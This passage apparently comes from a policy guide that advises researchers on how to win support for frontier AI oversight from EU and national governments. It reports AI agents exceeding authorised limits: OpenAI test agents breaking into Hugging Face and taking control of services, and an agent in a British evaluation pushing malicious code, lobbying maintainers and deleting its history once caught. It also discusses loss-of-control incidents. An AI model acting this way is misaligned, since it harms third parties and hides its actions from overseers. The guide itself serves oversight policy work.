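This result could be due to chance. Eight of the 27 member states signed at launch. If signing had nothing to do with appointing a regulator, the probability that none of those eight would be among the six is about 9%, and comparing many lists is likely to turn up some patterns like this.

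The pattern also depends on the dates. If Austria joined a day later, as its chancellery says, one of the six had signed, and the probability of finding at most one by chance is about 32%. The Future of Life Institute's June list gives a similar result because it includes Estonia, which signed at launch.

Among the 27 states, those that signed in September were only slightly more likely than the rest to have arrangements that the institute had rated as clear in June. Three of the eight signatories (Denmark, Finland and Ireland) had that rating, or 38%, compared with six of the 19 other states, or 32%. One more clear rating in either group would noticeably change the gap.

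Even a strong link would be hard to interpret. Finland and Norway had to choose whom to approach before the launch, and may have started with their neighbours and closest partners. Four of the eight EU signatories are Nordic or Baltic states. Some governments may also have been between elections or needed more than a few days to clear a text. A missing regulator is good evidence that a government has not carried out the AI Act, but to learn what it thinks about frontier AI, a researcher has to look at its budget and its positions in Brussels, and then ask the government directly.

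## Choosing the office, the moment and the argument

Which office to approach depends on the decision a researcher wants. A cyber agency can ask power companies which software they run, but it can't change the AI Act. A diplomat in Brussels can help change a draft law but can't pay for a testing team.

### What each office can deliver

The head of government's staff can end a dispute between two ministries, commit the country to an international text and decide what the leader says at an EU summit. They are few and deal with every subject, so they need a request that takes a single decision, such as whether the leader will use the next EU leaders' discussion of AI to support the Estonian and Finnish proposal for a joint response to AI incidents. They will probably pass a long plan for an institute to a ministry.

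A national security council brings the leader together with ministers such as those for defence, the interior and foreign affairs. It can make agencies work together, but its decisions do not by themselves provide money. Germany's council decided in June 2026 to create the country's testing institute. Some other states leave this work to a cabinet committee. Outsiders seldom address such a body directly and usually go through its secretariat or a ministry with a seat on it.

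The digital or economy ministry usually does the detailed work on AI. Its officials draft national laws, write instructions for the negotiators in Brussels and bid for money from the finance ministry. In many countries it also tries to attract AI investment. When Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, commented on the Hugging Face attack, he called for both stronger safeguards and a faster effort to build a European AI industry, as The Express Tribune's *German minister urges faster AI self-sufficiency after OpenAI test breach* (2026) reports.

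The interior ministry and the cyber agency can often act without a new law. They can run an exercise with hospitals, warn utilities about a flaw or negotiate with a developer for access to a model. They have less influence on AI legislation, and a cyber agency may not cover biological risks.

A country's delegate to the AI Board can question the AI Office in front of all the other governments, and could now ask how many AI incidents have affected each member state. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in November that developers had reported incidents but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Most delegates work for a ministry or regulator and will need its approval before asking.

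Diplomats at the permanent representation know which governments support an amendment and which would accept a weaker version. They follow instructions from the capital, so persuading a diplomat without persuading the ministry achieves little. They are most useful while a Council working group is discussing a text, and researchers help them most by giving them a sentence to insert into it.

Members of parliament can question ministers, hold hearings and move small sums in the budget. Their influence on EU law depends on the country.

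### Where parliament instructs ministers

In many member states a minister can negotiate in the Council and explain the result to parliament afterwards. Danish and Finnish ministers have to consult parliament first.

Before an important Council decision, a Danish minister presents a negotiating position to the European Affairs Committee of the Folketing, the Danish parliament. The minister may go ahead unless the committee members who object represent parties that together hold a majority of seats in parliament. Danish governments often lack a majority of their own, so they may need the opposition's consent to vote as they wish in Brussels.

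Finland's constitution requires the government to send parliament any EU proposal that would fall within parliament's powers if it were a national law. Specialist committees give their opinions to the Grand Committee, which states parliament's position. Ministers generally follow that position and have to explain why if they don't. The process starts soon after the Commission publishes a proposal, so members of parliament can influence Finland's position before negotiations have gone far.

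In both countries the mandate binds ministers politically. A minister who ignored it would still cast a valid vote in the Council but might lose office at home.

A researcher who wants Denmark to support an amendment on frontier models should therefore brief the committee members of several parties, including opposition parties, as well as the ministry. The best time is weeks before the minister appears, because parties have usually settled their positions by the day of the meeting. A parliamentary mandate matters much less for decisions that don't go through the Council, such as whether a cyber agency buys access to a model.

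### The political calendar

| Date | Event | What is still open beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Until 31 December 2026 | Irish presidency of the Council | Questions that Ireland hands over unfinished |
| January to June 2027 | Lithuanian presidency | Details of meetings and draft texts |
| 5 February 2027 | EU leaders discuss AI at Alden Biesen | Each government's written position |
| March and April 2027 | Elections in Estonia and Finland | Party programmes, then coalition agreements |
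| Spring 2027 | Many ministries bid for money for 2028 | New budget lines |
| July to December 2027 | Greek presidency | Most of its programme |
| 15 October 2027 | Euro-area governments publish draft budgets | Small amendments in parliament |

Draft laws are easiest to change while officials are still writing them. By the time a cabinet adopts a text, ministries have made concessions to each other and will resist reopening it. Budgets, too, are easiest to change early. Euro-area governments must publish the next year's draft budget by 15 October and adopt the budget by 31 December, but ministries often negotiate new spending months earlier. If a ministry first receives a proposal for a new team in October, the proposal will probably have to wait a year.

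A coalition agreement can change policy faster than either, because parties may write it within weeks and officials then treat its promises as instructions. Negotiators choose mostly from what the parties have already proposed, so researchers in Estonia and Finland should approach party policy staff this winter rather than wait for the coalition talks.

The country that holds the Council presidency chairs most working groups and writes the compromise texts. This gives it considerable influence over which subjects advance, but the other governments want a neutral chair, so it can't simply promote its own position. Ireland chose competitiveness, values and security as its priorities, and frontier AI could fit under any of them. Lithuania will have planned most of its programme by now, but Greece still has time to add a meeting on AI incidents or model evaluation.

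The governments are also negotiating the EU budget for 2028–2034. Arab48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026) cites a Reuters report that they disagree about how much of it to spend on competitiveness, and that this is delaying the planned AI computing centres. Anyone who wants long-term EU money for testing models will be competing with those centres and needs the finance ministry's attention as well as the digital ministry's.

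#### What 5 February can produce

EU leaders also met at Alden Biesen on 12 February 2026 to discuss competitiveness. They adopted no formal conclusions, which is usual for such meetings (Papunen and Worum, 2026, *Outcome of the 12 February 2026 EU leaders' competitiveness retreat*). Five weeks later they endorsed an action plan with deadlines up to the end of 2027 (Costa, 2026, *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference*). The discussion of AI may well follow the same pattern, with an exchange of views in February and a formal text in March at the earliest.

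For February, a researcher should contact the leader's EU adviser in the first half of January. The adviser will have other subjects to prepare, so can probably use only one paragraph. If the leaders show interest, the next opportunity is in the weeks before the March summit, when diplomats negotiate the draft conclusions.

The leaders' first AI discussion took months to arrange. In late June 2026 dozens of members of the European Parliament, led by the Dutch Green Reinier van Lanschot, sent António Costa a letter asking for a special summit on AI. On 2 July Costa promised to propose a discussion. InfoCom reported that three weeks later his office was still considering three dates and the agenda was still open. It isn't clear how much the letter contributed, because more than 100 experts consulted by the Commission had also asked for attention at the highest level.

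### What changed after the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI said a few days later that its own models were responsible (Hendrix, 2026, *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack*). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking skills and had made them less likely to refuse cyber tasks. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO. Alliancy's *Cyberattaque contre Hugging Face* reports that they carried out over 17,600 automated actions, obtained administrator rights and took control of critical services.

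#### The first reactions

The German government responded within days. A spokesperson for the digital ministry said that the growing abilities of AI models were massively changing the threat, and pointed to the planned security institute as evidence that the government was acting (Deutschlandfunk's *Hackerangriff von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026)). But the National Security Council had already decided to create the institute six weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

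*EU-Politiker wollen Konsequenzen nach KI-Hackerangriff* (dts Nachrichtenagentur, 2026) quotes three members of the European Parliament who found support for different policies in the same break-in. The liberal Svenja Hahn wanted powerful European AI to protect companies. The Green Alexandra Geese said OpenAI had to report the break-in under Article 55 and called it a test of the AI Office's confidence. Martin Schirdewan of the Left asked for safety rules and independence from American technology companies.

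Soares reported that by the end of July the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, was calling Europe's response "silence". This was too harsh, since German ministers had already spoken. On 31 July Commission officials also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Virkkunen later said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, but she was probably referring to other incidents.

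#### What followed by November

The attack clearly changed what leaders said. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, Ursula von der Leyen mentioned the attack and said that developers of self-improving models should slow down. The steps she announced were a meeting with the leading companies and joint work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluation and early warning (Help Net Security, *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers*, 2026). Five days later, the Call for Control cited similar incidents.

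Il Foglio's *Just as in space, Europe is also capable of defending itself* (2026) argues that Europe's priority shifted from ethics to defence, but the shift started before the attack became public. Claude Mythos had alarmed the German government in the spring, and the Commission's action plan on cybersecurity dates from 7 July.

Enforcement also became more active, though the attack can explain only part of this. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers. Some concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). The Office had gained these powers on 2 August under a timetable set in 2024, so it might have sent similar requests without the attack. The questions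 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November are better evidence of the attack's influence, because they were specifically about the incidents.

The attack did not change the law. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to models that are still in testing. A Commission official replied that it does apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A court may have to decide. No government has amended the Act to resolve the dispute, and in November Virkkunen still described a formal investigation as a possible next step.

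An incident therefore helps most when someone has already written a proposal and an official already supports it. The researcher can then offer an accurate one-page account of what happened and explain which decision would have made a difference. Early reports need checking. Alliancy, for instance, dates the intrusion to 16–20 July, although Hugging Face had disclosed it by the 16th. An official who repeats a researcher's error to a minister is unlikely to consult that researcher again.

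### Five arguments and where to use them

#### Cyber attack

This argument suits cyber agencies, interior ministries and security councils, because defending networks is already their job. The Hugging Face attack shows that AI agents can carry out a long intrusion against a real company. In a British evaluation, an agent submitted a malicious change to an open-source project, tried to persuade the maintainers to accept it, and deleted part of its history after they detected it (Alliancy's *La cyberdéfense de l’État face à une double menace*).

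The strongest objection is that most attackers don't need frontier AI. Recent leaks from French public bodies may have begun with stolen passwords, a lack of two-factor authentication or an infected home computer. A ministry might protect more people by fixing these weaknesses than by testing models.

An agency should fix its security weaknesses in any case, and a researcher who denies this will lose the agency's trust. But AI agents can look for the same weaknesses in thousands of organisations at once, so agencies have less time to fix them. Knowing what the newest models can exploit also helps an agency decide what to fix first.

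#### Biological misuse

A model might help someone obtain, grow or modify a dangerous pathogen. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and do not prove that anyone could have succeeded. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI warns against ignoring biological risks just because there has been no visible "warning shot".

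Critics can reply that information is rarely the main obstacle, because an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and a model's advice may not replace years of laboratory experience. This is a good objection, and public evidence does not settle how much current models help a novice with the practical work.

The argument therefore works best with a security council, a defence ministry or the civil protection staff of a health ministry. They can do more with it than a digital ministry can, because they may be able to see confidential test results and can act on other parts of the problem, for example by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

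#### Loss of control

The July incidents changed this argument most. Virkkunen has cited cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators lost control of agents, according to Punto Informatico. She also said companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

Pierre Delcher, who leads threat research at the French security firm HarfangLab, disputes that the Hugging Face attack shows AI escaping human control. He says OpenAI is responsible, since it chose the task, the tools and the level of supervision. In his view, a system connected to the internet is not "highly isolated", and OpenAI could have used stricter isolation methods that experts have known about for years.

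He is right about responsibility, but a developer's carelessness can lead to loss of control. Whatever the reason, the agents went beyond what OpenAI had authorised. His criticism also supports a practical request for independent checks of how developers contain their models during dangerous tests. The incidents are much weaker evidence that a future system could permanently resist everyone who tried to stop it.

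No national agency can supervise an American laboratory on its own, so the best audiences are the AI Board delegate and the head of government's staff, who can press the AI Office for answers or support an international agreement.

#### Dependence on foreign models

Economy ministries, defence ministries and leaders' offices already worry that a foreign government could restrict access to AI. The Biden administration's AI chip export rule, which the Trump administration rescinded, set stricter licensing conditions for Greece, Portugal, Poland, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania than for many other EU countries. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) notes that these six countries strongly supported many American security initiatives, so being a close ally did not guarantee equal access. KultureGeek's *Hugging Face piratée* reports that Anthropic temporarily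 withdrew its model Fable because of export restrictions, though a specialist source should confirm this before it goes in a briefing.

The attack on Hugging Face is another example. When the company tried to analyse the intrusion, commercial models refused to help, so it used a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run (Bada (2026), in *Piraté par un agent IA, Hugging Face a dû se défendre*). The refusals came from the models' safeguards, and Hugging Face is itself American, so defenders anywhere may depend on a developer's rules about who can use its model for security work.

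The main difficulty with this argument is that a government can accept it and spend all the money on data centres. Wildberger drew roughly that conclusion in July. A European model could also be as dangerous as an American one. Researchers who use this argument should ask for the ability to test any model the state relies on, including European ones.

#### Trust as a condition of adoption

Von der Leyen now says that Europe can gain the most from AI without developing the frontier technology itself. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) describes this as a marked change from 2025. If hospitals and manufacturers are to adopt foreign models, someone has to check whether those models are reliable. This argument gives economy and digital ministries a reason, in line with their existing goals, to support testing.

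There is little evidence that making AI trustworthy increases its adoption. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, cites a Deloitte figure of 26% to argue that trustworthy AI has higher adoption rates. But organisations with trustworthy systems may also have better managers and more money, so the figure does not show that trustworthiness caused the higher adoption. Companies have also adopted AI quickly without independent tests of frontier models.

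A ministry persuaded by this argument may prefer labels or consumer information to tests for offensive cyber capabilities, so the argument works best after one that explains what the tests are for.

### Answering three common objections

#### "Safety rules cost competitiveness"

Several leaders have sought looser AI rules. In June 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for the rules to be paused, and in April 2026 Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, sought an exemption for industrial applications. Merz also chairs the council that created Germany's testing institute, so seeking looser rules need not conflict with supporting AI testing.

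The AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to the few, mostly American developers of the most capable models. A Portuguese manufacturer that uses such a model doesn't have to assess it for biological risk and may benefit if the developer does. A researcher should acknowledge that the costs are more serious for Mistral or a future European competitor.

American retaliation may be a larger economic risk than paperwork. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Donald Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A government worried about retaliation can still fund a testing team, which imposes no duties on anyone.

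#### "Present harms come first"

Discrimination, fraud and sexual deepfakes already hurt people, and a minister can reasonably put these harms first. Work on them can compete directly with work on frontier AI for money and specialists. Researchers who request funding for frontier AI work should therefore not ask for it to be taken from a data protection authority or a service for victims.

Some of the supposedly future harms have already happened, however, including to Hugging Face. Preparation also has to begin before an attack, since a government needs time to recruit and train a testing team. The most persuasive requests also help with current problems. A cyber team that studies advanced models, for example, can use what it learns to protect hospitals from ordinary criminals.

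#### "A small state cannot matter"

Small states can write proposals and find partners, though they can't force a developer to delay a model. Finland helped start the Call for Control, and Estonia joined Finland in proposing a common EU response to incidents. Small states also chair the Council in turn, as Ireland is doing now and Lithuania will from January.

Even a small government with no influence abroad has to find and repair the weaknesses in its own networks.

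### An example: money for a small evaluation team

A hypothetical euro-area country of ten million people has no institute that tests frontier models. Its cyber agency belongs to the interior ministry, its digital ministry handles the AI Act, and the next election is two years away. A group of researchers wants the state to pay about €3 million a year for the kind of ten-person team described earlier, and to let the team run some tests of its own.

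The researchers should take the request to the cyber agency in January 2027, so that the agency has time to work out the cost and persuade the interior ministry before the spring budget talks. The finance ministry would decide over the summer, parliament would vote in the autumn, and the team could start in 2028. Meanwhile, the agency could assign two existing employees to read published evaluations. This would show whether the work was useful before the agency received the larger sum.

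The researchers should base their argument on the threat of cyber attacks. The agency has to protect hospitals and utilities, but it can't judge on its own which new model abilities threaten them. The proposal should promise something a budget official can check, such as a list of urgent repairs within a month of each major model release. The agency will probably object that it needs the money for basic security. The researchers can respond by making the urgent repairs part of the team's job.

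CFG's *AI Preparedness* offers some support for the team. It selects twenty policy options from more than forty and rates six as very urgent, including hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay. These ratings are the evaluators' judgements, not estimates of what the team would achieve. The hiring option also highlights the issue of pay, which the agency should settle before it asks for ten posts it may be unable to fill.

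The other offices are less suitable for this request:

- The digital ministry has more influence on AI policy, but its staff are preparing for the high-risk rules and might turn the team into an AI Act unit. It should still see the proposal early, because it could block it later.
- The leader's office could overrule a reluctant finance ministry. Asking it first would annoy the agency that has to run the team, so it is better kept for a deadlock in the summer.
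- A security council would be the right place to ask for a full institute with access to classified material. Ten posts are too small a matter for it.
- The AI Board delegate and the permanent representation have no national money to give.
- Parliament could add the sum in the autumn, but a single year's amendment would make it hard to offer anyone a permanent job.

Asking in November 2026 would be too late for the 2027 budget and earlier than necessary for the next one. Waiting until after the leaders' discussion in February might provide a helpful quotation, but would give the agency several weeks less to prepare.

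If the researchers cited biological misuse, their request would fall outside the agency's remit. If they cited loss of control, officials would ask why the AI Office was not dealing with it. The money could go to data centres if they cited dependence, or to product labels if they cited trust. The researchers can discuss any of these if an official raises them, but the written request should keep to one argument.

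Two events would change the plan. If AI agents attacked a hospital in the country before the spring, the researchers should send the same costed proposal to the leader's office within days and tell the agency they are doing so. If the government fell, they should shorten the proposal to one sentence that names the agency, the ten posts and the annual cost, and give it to every party likely to join the next coalition.

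## Advisory seats, hearings and consultations

Governments and EU institutions also invite advice through appointed bodies, hearings and written consultations. These channels give researchers a recognised role and often a public record, but someone else usually chooses the question, and few governments are required to respond to the advice.

### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel gives the EU independent technical advice on frontier models. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), they advise the AI Office and national authorities on systemic risks and on how to classify and evaluate models. The membership list in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* includes 47 nationals of EU member states, at least one from each of the 27. The members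 nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair.

Members serve in a personal capacity, so the Maltese member does not represent Malta. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* bars them from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence.

The AI Office usually sets the panel's question. The Commission can then appoint a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel, and it pays them. Members may also start work on their own initiative, but the regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office requests. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions unless this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. The regulation does not oblige the Commission to reply to the opinions.

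The panel's clearest effect so far has been on the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's loss-of-control incidents. It contributed questions to them after a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. It is unclear which questions came from the panel, so outsiders can't tell how much it changed the requests. Still, such requests are legally binding, as Mondaq explains, and few advisory bodies influence anything binding within six months of their appointment.

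The panel was still scoping its first projects when it held its first in-person meeting on 23 November. The projects cover evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The AI Office also invited members to suggest further topics, so this is a good time for outside researchers to send a member relevant results. If three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside stakeholders. The Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions.

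Researchers who want a seat will probably have to wait until 2028, because the Commission fills vacancies first from a reserve list of earlier applicants. The first call for applications opened on 16 June 2025 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), almost a year before the appointments. On a similar timetable, the next call would open around mid-2027.

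#### How a member state calls on the experts

Article 69 of the AI Act lets member states call on the panel's experts for help with enforcement, for which they may have to pay a fee. A market surveillance authority sends the AI Office a request that states its purpose and why the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of receiving the complete request. It considers the panel's capacity and whether all member states can get access to experts. It must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

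This could help a country with few AI specialists, but only with enforcing the Act. A Slovenian regulator could use the procedure when investigating a prohibited AI practice, but a Slovenian security council could not use it to find out whether a new model threatened the electricity grid. A country without a market surveillance authority may also have difficulty. The regulation sets out a detailed procedure only for these authorities, although the panel's secretariat also handles requests from member states.

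#### How the panel raises an alert

According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class.

Suppose a university team in Vilnius finds that a popular model can help a novice attack industrial control systems across Europe. The team can't issue an alert itself, but it can give its evidence to a panel member. The process would then run as follows:

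1. The member drafts an alert with the facts, the reasons and the developer's point of contact.
2. At least 31 of the 60 members vote for it.
3. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act. It can, for example, demand documents or evaluate the model.
4. If it decides to act, it informs the AI Board first.

If the panel needs a developer's internal documents for one of its tasks, the task's rapporteur, with the support of at least 20 members, can ask the Commission to request them. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses. The regulation does not require reasons when the AI Office closes an alert without acting. This is a weakness, because an alert is the panel's most serious step.

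Winning 31 votes takes time, so if attackers could use the finding within days, the Vilnius team should also contact the AI Office and the national cyber agency directly.

### The AI Board's subgroups

Subgroups do much of the AI Board's detailed work, and governments choose their members. In a letter of 28 July 2025, *Member States’ nominations for ‘Phase III’ AI Board sub-groups*, the European Commission's AI Office gave governments until 15 September to nominate representatives to several new subgroups, including one for market surveillance authorities. To find out who sits on a subgroup, researchers can ask their government's permanent representation, which received the letter.

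Governments can send people other than officials to the Board. The European Commission's *Attendance List* (2024) for the Board's meeting of 10 September 2024 shows that Austria sent representatives of the University of Graz as well as its Federal Chancellery. Under the European Commission's *Article 65*, the Board can also invite members of the Advisory Forum to its subgroups as observers. The Forum is a separate, broader body representing companies, universities and civil society. ENISA and the European standards organisations have permanent seats on it, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*.

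For most researchers, the practical route to the Board is through their country's delegate. Politico cited a draft agenda for the Board's meeting of 17 September 2026 that included a technical briefing on recent AI incidents. A delegate who had received two precise questions a week earlier could have put them to the European Commission there. The Commission publishes agendas, participant lists and minutes in its register of expert groups.

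The AI Board does not have to reply to outsiders, and their influence on it is hard to trace. According to the European Commission's *Seventh AI Board meeting*, member states used the Board to comment on a code of practice for labelling AI-generated content. The code's second draft also incorporated written feedback from hundreds of participants and observers, so it would be difficult to show that any one person had changed it.

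### The Expert Forum on Frontier AI

The AI Office set up the Expert Forum to advise on how Europe could develop frontier AI or secure access to it. It chose participants through an open call and held the first meeting in April 2026. People without a place could submit a written statement, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

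The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026) describes a summary that the AI Office published in July. The summary drew on more than 100 experts from AI developers, investors, universities and think tanks. Representatives of member states and the Commission also took part. The experts thought the next one or two years could be decisive for Europe's position, and considered computing infrastructure and the energy to run it the most urgent priorities. They also wanted Europe to be able to choose and control the models it uses.

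These findings reflect the AI Office's question. It had asked how to improve Europe's "competitiveness, sovereignty and security", so it heard a good deal about data centres and investment. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November by the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, instead emphasises safety and security, calling them "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. It also says that Europe must be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them. A researcher asking a ministry for a testing team can cite both documents, because a government would struggle to choose and control models it cannot evaluate.

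The July summary does not represent the Commission's official position, and the Commission does not have to accept the recommendations. The AI Office has promised to prioritise them, work with others to carry them out and publish updates. It also plans workshops and further requests for written input, where people who missed the April meeting can take part.

### National councils and parliamentary offices

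National advisory bodies differ most in whom they serve. Some advise a minister, while parliamentary technology assessment offices study new technologies for members of parliament.

| Body | Who appoints or runs it | Who sets the question | Government reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Advisory Council (Ireland) | Enterprise minister | Government or the council | No legal duty |
| AI Commission (France, 2023–24) | Prime minister | Prime minister | No legal duty |
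| AI advisory council (Spain, set up in 2020) | Digital ministry | Mainly the ministry | No legal duty |
| German Ethics Council | President of the Bundestag, on proposals from parliament and government | The council, parliament or government | No legal duty |
| WRR (Netherlands) | Government, by royal decree | The council or government | Customary |
| OPECST (France) | Both houses of parliament, from their own members | Parliament | No legal duty |
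| TAB (Germany) | A research institute under contract to the Bundestag | Bundestag committees | No legal duty |
| Rathenau Institute (Netherlands) | Its own board, with public funding | Mostly the institute | No legal duty |

Advisory councils can be close to ministers without having much influence on frontier AI. The Irish council has advised on subjects such as police use of facial recognition, which matter to the public but have little to do with the most capable models. The French commission delivered 25 recommendations in March 2024. Its members included people from Mistral, Google and Meta, who would not be eligible for the EU's Scientific Panel under its rules. Its co-chair, Anne Bouverot, then prepared the February 2025 summit in Paris as President Macron's envoy, which may have given her more influence than the commission's report did.

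The WRR, a scientific council that advises the Dutch government on long-term policy, published a report on AI in 2021 at the cabinet's request. The report compared AI to earlier technologies, such as electricity, that changed the whole of society. The cabinet replied in writing the following year. Readers can use such a reply to compare each recommendation with what the government promised, but the process is too slow for questions about a newly released model.

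Parliamentary offices can sometimes work faster. TAB published a study of ChatGPT in April 2023, within five months of the chatbot's launch. OPECST finished a report on generative AI in late 2024 with 18 recommendations, some of them intended for the Paris summit. OPECST's members are deputies and senators, so they can raise the findings in debates and propose amendments. TAB's authors are researchers, so they rely on members of the Bundestag to do this. The Rathenau Institute publishes for the public as well as for parliament.

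Outside researchers can contribute to these studies without a seat, because the authors interview specialists and often ask them to check drafts. The best time to get in touch is when an office announces a study, since the authors are still deciding what to cover.

### Recent hearings and inquiries

Ireland's parliament created a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, chaired by Malcolm Byrne. The committee heard from regulators, academics and organisations representing groups such as children and older people, and published its first interim report in December 2025. Its recommendations included a properly resourced national AI office. The government published the outline of a bill to create one in February 2026, but had already announced the office in 2025, so the committee probably added pressure but did not start the policy. Its hearings dealt mainly with everyday uses of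 AI. Researchers who want an Irish hearing on loss of control could suggest one to the committee, with a list of possible witnesses.

The Scientific Panel's October meeting was closer to an inquiry into frontier AI, though it was not a public hearing. The experts discussed the loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The Commission has not reported any recommendations from the meeting. The official response was the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

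The EU leaders' meeting in Dublin was a less formal hearing. Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch spoke to the leaders but published no joint recommendations for them to accept or reject.

Committee members usually suggest the witnesses for a parliamentary hearing, and committee staff make the arrangements. A researcher can offer to testify by sending members and staff a one-page note on what the testimony would add. Suggesting a question for the minister also helps, because the answer goes on the record and members can return to it a year later.

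### National nominees to the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on the risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is also on the EU's Scientific Panel, chairs it. Researchers write the report, and a separate panel of government nominees advises the chair on its content. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the nominees also promote the findings in their own countries. They come from the 30 countries invited to the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and from the UN, the OECD and the EU.

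Six EU member states had nominees in July 2025:

- **France:** Guillaume Avrin, the government's national coordinator for AI
- **Germany:** Antonio Krüger, head of the research centre DFKI
- **Ireland:** Ciarán Seoighe, deputy head of the public research funder
- **Italy:** Andrea Monti, legal expert for the undersecretary responsible for digital transformation
- **Netherlands:** Haroon Sheikh, senior research fellow at the WRR
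- **Spain:** Nuria Oliver, director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante

These different choices suggest that each government follows its own procedure, and a ministry may simply ask someone it already trusts. The other 21 member states, including Finland, had no nominee of their own. The EU nominated Juha Heikkilä of the AI Office.

In the six countries, a researcher can ask the digital ministry when it will next review its nomination and suggest a candidate. It may be more useful to ask the current nominee to present each new edition to the cyber agency and the relevant parliamentary committee, since promoting the findings is part of the role. An official like Avrin can bring the findings directly into government work, while an academic may find it easier to defend a conclusion that the minister dislikes.

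### Answering a consultation on a national AI bill

A national bill can determine which authorities enforce the AI Act, what information they share, how they impose fines and what they report to parliament, but it can't change the duties that the Act places on model developers. If a respondent asks for the bill to ban dangerous models, officials can't act on the request, however well argued it is.

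Suppose a draft bill makes a telecoms regulator the single point of contact but contains no rule on warnings about frontier models. A researcher could propose this addition:

> If the single point of contact receives credible information about a systemic risk from a general-purpose AI model, it shall inform the national cybersecurity agency without delay. Within ten working days, it shall decide whether to ask the Commission to use its powers under Article 88(2) of the AI Act.

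The response should say where in the bill this text belongs, which problem it solves and roughly how much staff time it would take, and two pages are enough for this. Here, the problem is that a regulator might receive a warning and have no duty to pass it on to the agency that protects hospitals and power stations. The change would take a few days of staff time per case.

Officials may have to sort hundreds of responses by article, so it helps to follow the order of the bill and answer the ministry's questions by number. The request should come before the background. Respondents should also state who funds their work, since officials will want to know.

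The rules on who may respond vary by country. Dutch ministries put many draft laws on a public website where anyone can comment. German ministries mainly consult the federal states and associations, so a researcher there may do better to work with an association. A ministry can still read an uninvited letter, though.

A ministry that rejects the proposal may explain why in the explanatory memorandum or in a summary of the responses. The researcher can then address those reasons in a note to the parliamentary committee examining the bill. If the final law contains the proposed wording, that is good evidence of influence, though other respondents may have asked for the same thing.

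### Choosing between a seat, a hearing and a submission

| | Seat on an advisory body | Hearing | Written submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Regular contact with officials, sometimes confidential documents | An hour or two with politicians | No guaranteed contact |
| Independence | Rules on outside work and on what members may disclose | Witnesses can say what they think | Authors can say what they think |
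| Time | Several days a year or more, often for years | A few days | One to three days |
| Public record | Often the final advice, rarely the discussion | Usually a video or transcript | Often published, depending on the country |

A written submission is the best first step for most researchers. It takes little effort, and a committee that finds it useful may invite the author to a hearing. Hearings are most valuable when politicians have a decision to make soon, or when a researcher wants a minister to take a public position.

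An advisory seat is worth the time if the body sees drafts or confidential evidence before the government decides. The main drawback is often the loss of freedom to publish. If a member of the Scientific Panel learns from a developer's confidential documents that its safeguards are weak, they can help write an alert but can't give the documents to a newspaper. A researcher whose main work is public criticism of AI companies may therefore achieve more outside the panel. An organisation with several staff can let one person take a seat while others continue to publish, as long as that person doesn't share confidential information with colleagues.

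### How advisory bodies become decorative

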